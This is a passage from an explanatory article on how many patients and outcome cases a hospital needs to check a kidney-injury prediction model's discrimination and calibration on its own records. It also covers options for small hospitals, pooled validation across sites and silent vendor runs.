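The calibration slope usually needs the most. Riley's formula for it is equivalent to

patients = 1 ÷ (SE² × I × V),

where I is the average of p(1 − p) over all patients, p is the predicted risk, and V is the variance of the patients' log-odds, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). If the log-odds follow a bell curve among patients with the outcome and another among those without it, an AUROC of 0.85 and a 3% rate imply that I is 0.0257 and V is 1.83. Riley and colleagues treat this bell-curve assumption as a last resort and prefer the model's real spread of predictions, which a hospital can get from a pilot run.

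| Measure | Margin | Patients | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | ±0.05 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Observed ÷ predicted cases | Within about 25% | 2,500 | 75 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.15 | 3,640 | 109 |

The hospital therefore needs about 3,640 patients in this subgroup. At the Utrecht emergency department, patients with an eGFR below 60 made 28.8% of visits. If the same share applied to admissions, the hospital would need records of about 12,600 admissions, which a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would accumulate in less than eight months.

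The answer of 109 cases is close to the rule of thumb, but it won't always be. For a real COVID-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculate that 949 patients with 408 events are needed. The event was much more common in that group and the predicted risks were less spread out, so each case gave less information about the slope.

These numbers count patients. As with the veteran women in the Michigan study, repeated scores for the same patient don't add cases.

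### Hospitals with few patients or staff

Small hospitals can find this difficult. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would need two and a half years of records for the subgroup above, and data analysts are scarce. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system or had high operating margins were more likely to have made these checks.

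Testing a model takes far fewer cases than refitting one, because none of them go into training. A year of past records with 5,000 admissions and 70 cases of stage 2 or worse acute kidney injury is enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.85 to within ±0.05 and the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about a quarter. That would have been enough to detect the fall at Michigan, where the AUROC for this outcome was 0.12 lower than at the VA, and to catch a model that predicts twice the true risk. It wouldn't be enough to compare the model's performance in women and men or to judge it in patients with poor kidney function.

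For those questions, several small hospitals that use the same model could follow one protocol and combine their counts. The combined figure can hide a hospital where the model fails, so each should also check its own overall result. A hospital with a fixed number of records can also use Riley and colleagues' method in reverse, entering that number into their free software to find out, before it starts the test, how wide the margins of error will be.

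The work of running a model on past records depends on the model. *External validation and comparative performance of four risk scores*, published in October 2026, compared four AKI scores in critically ill adults, chosen partly because every input could be rebuilt from routine admission data. A hospital could do the same for a score with a dozen inputs. A deep network with thousands of inputs is much harder to run on past records, so the vendor would have to supply the replay, which stored requests made possible for Sun and colleagues in Germany.

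A hospital that can do no other validation can still ask the vendor to run the model silently for a few months, then compare the sum of the predicted risks with the number of patients who developed AKI. With 20,000 admissions a year and a 1.4% AKI rate, three months yield about 70 cases. A hospital with a quarter of the admissions and the same rate would need a year to reach that number.
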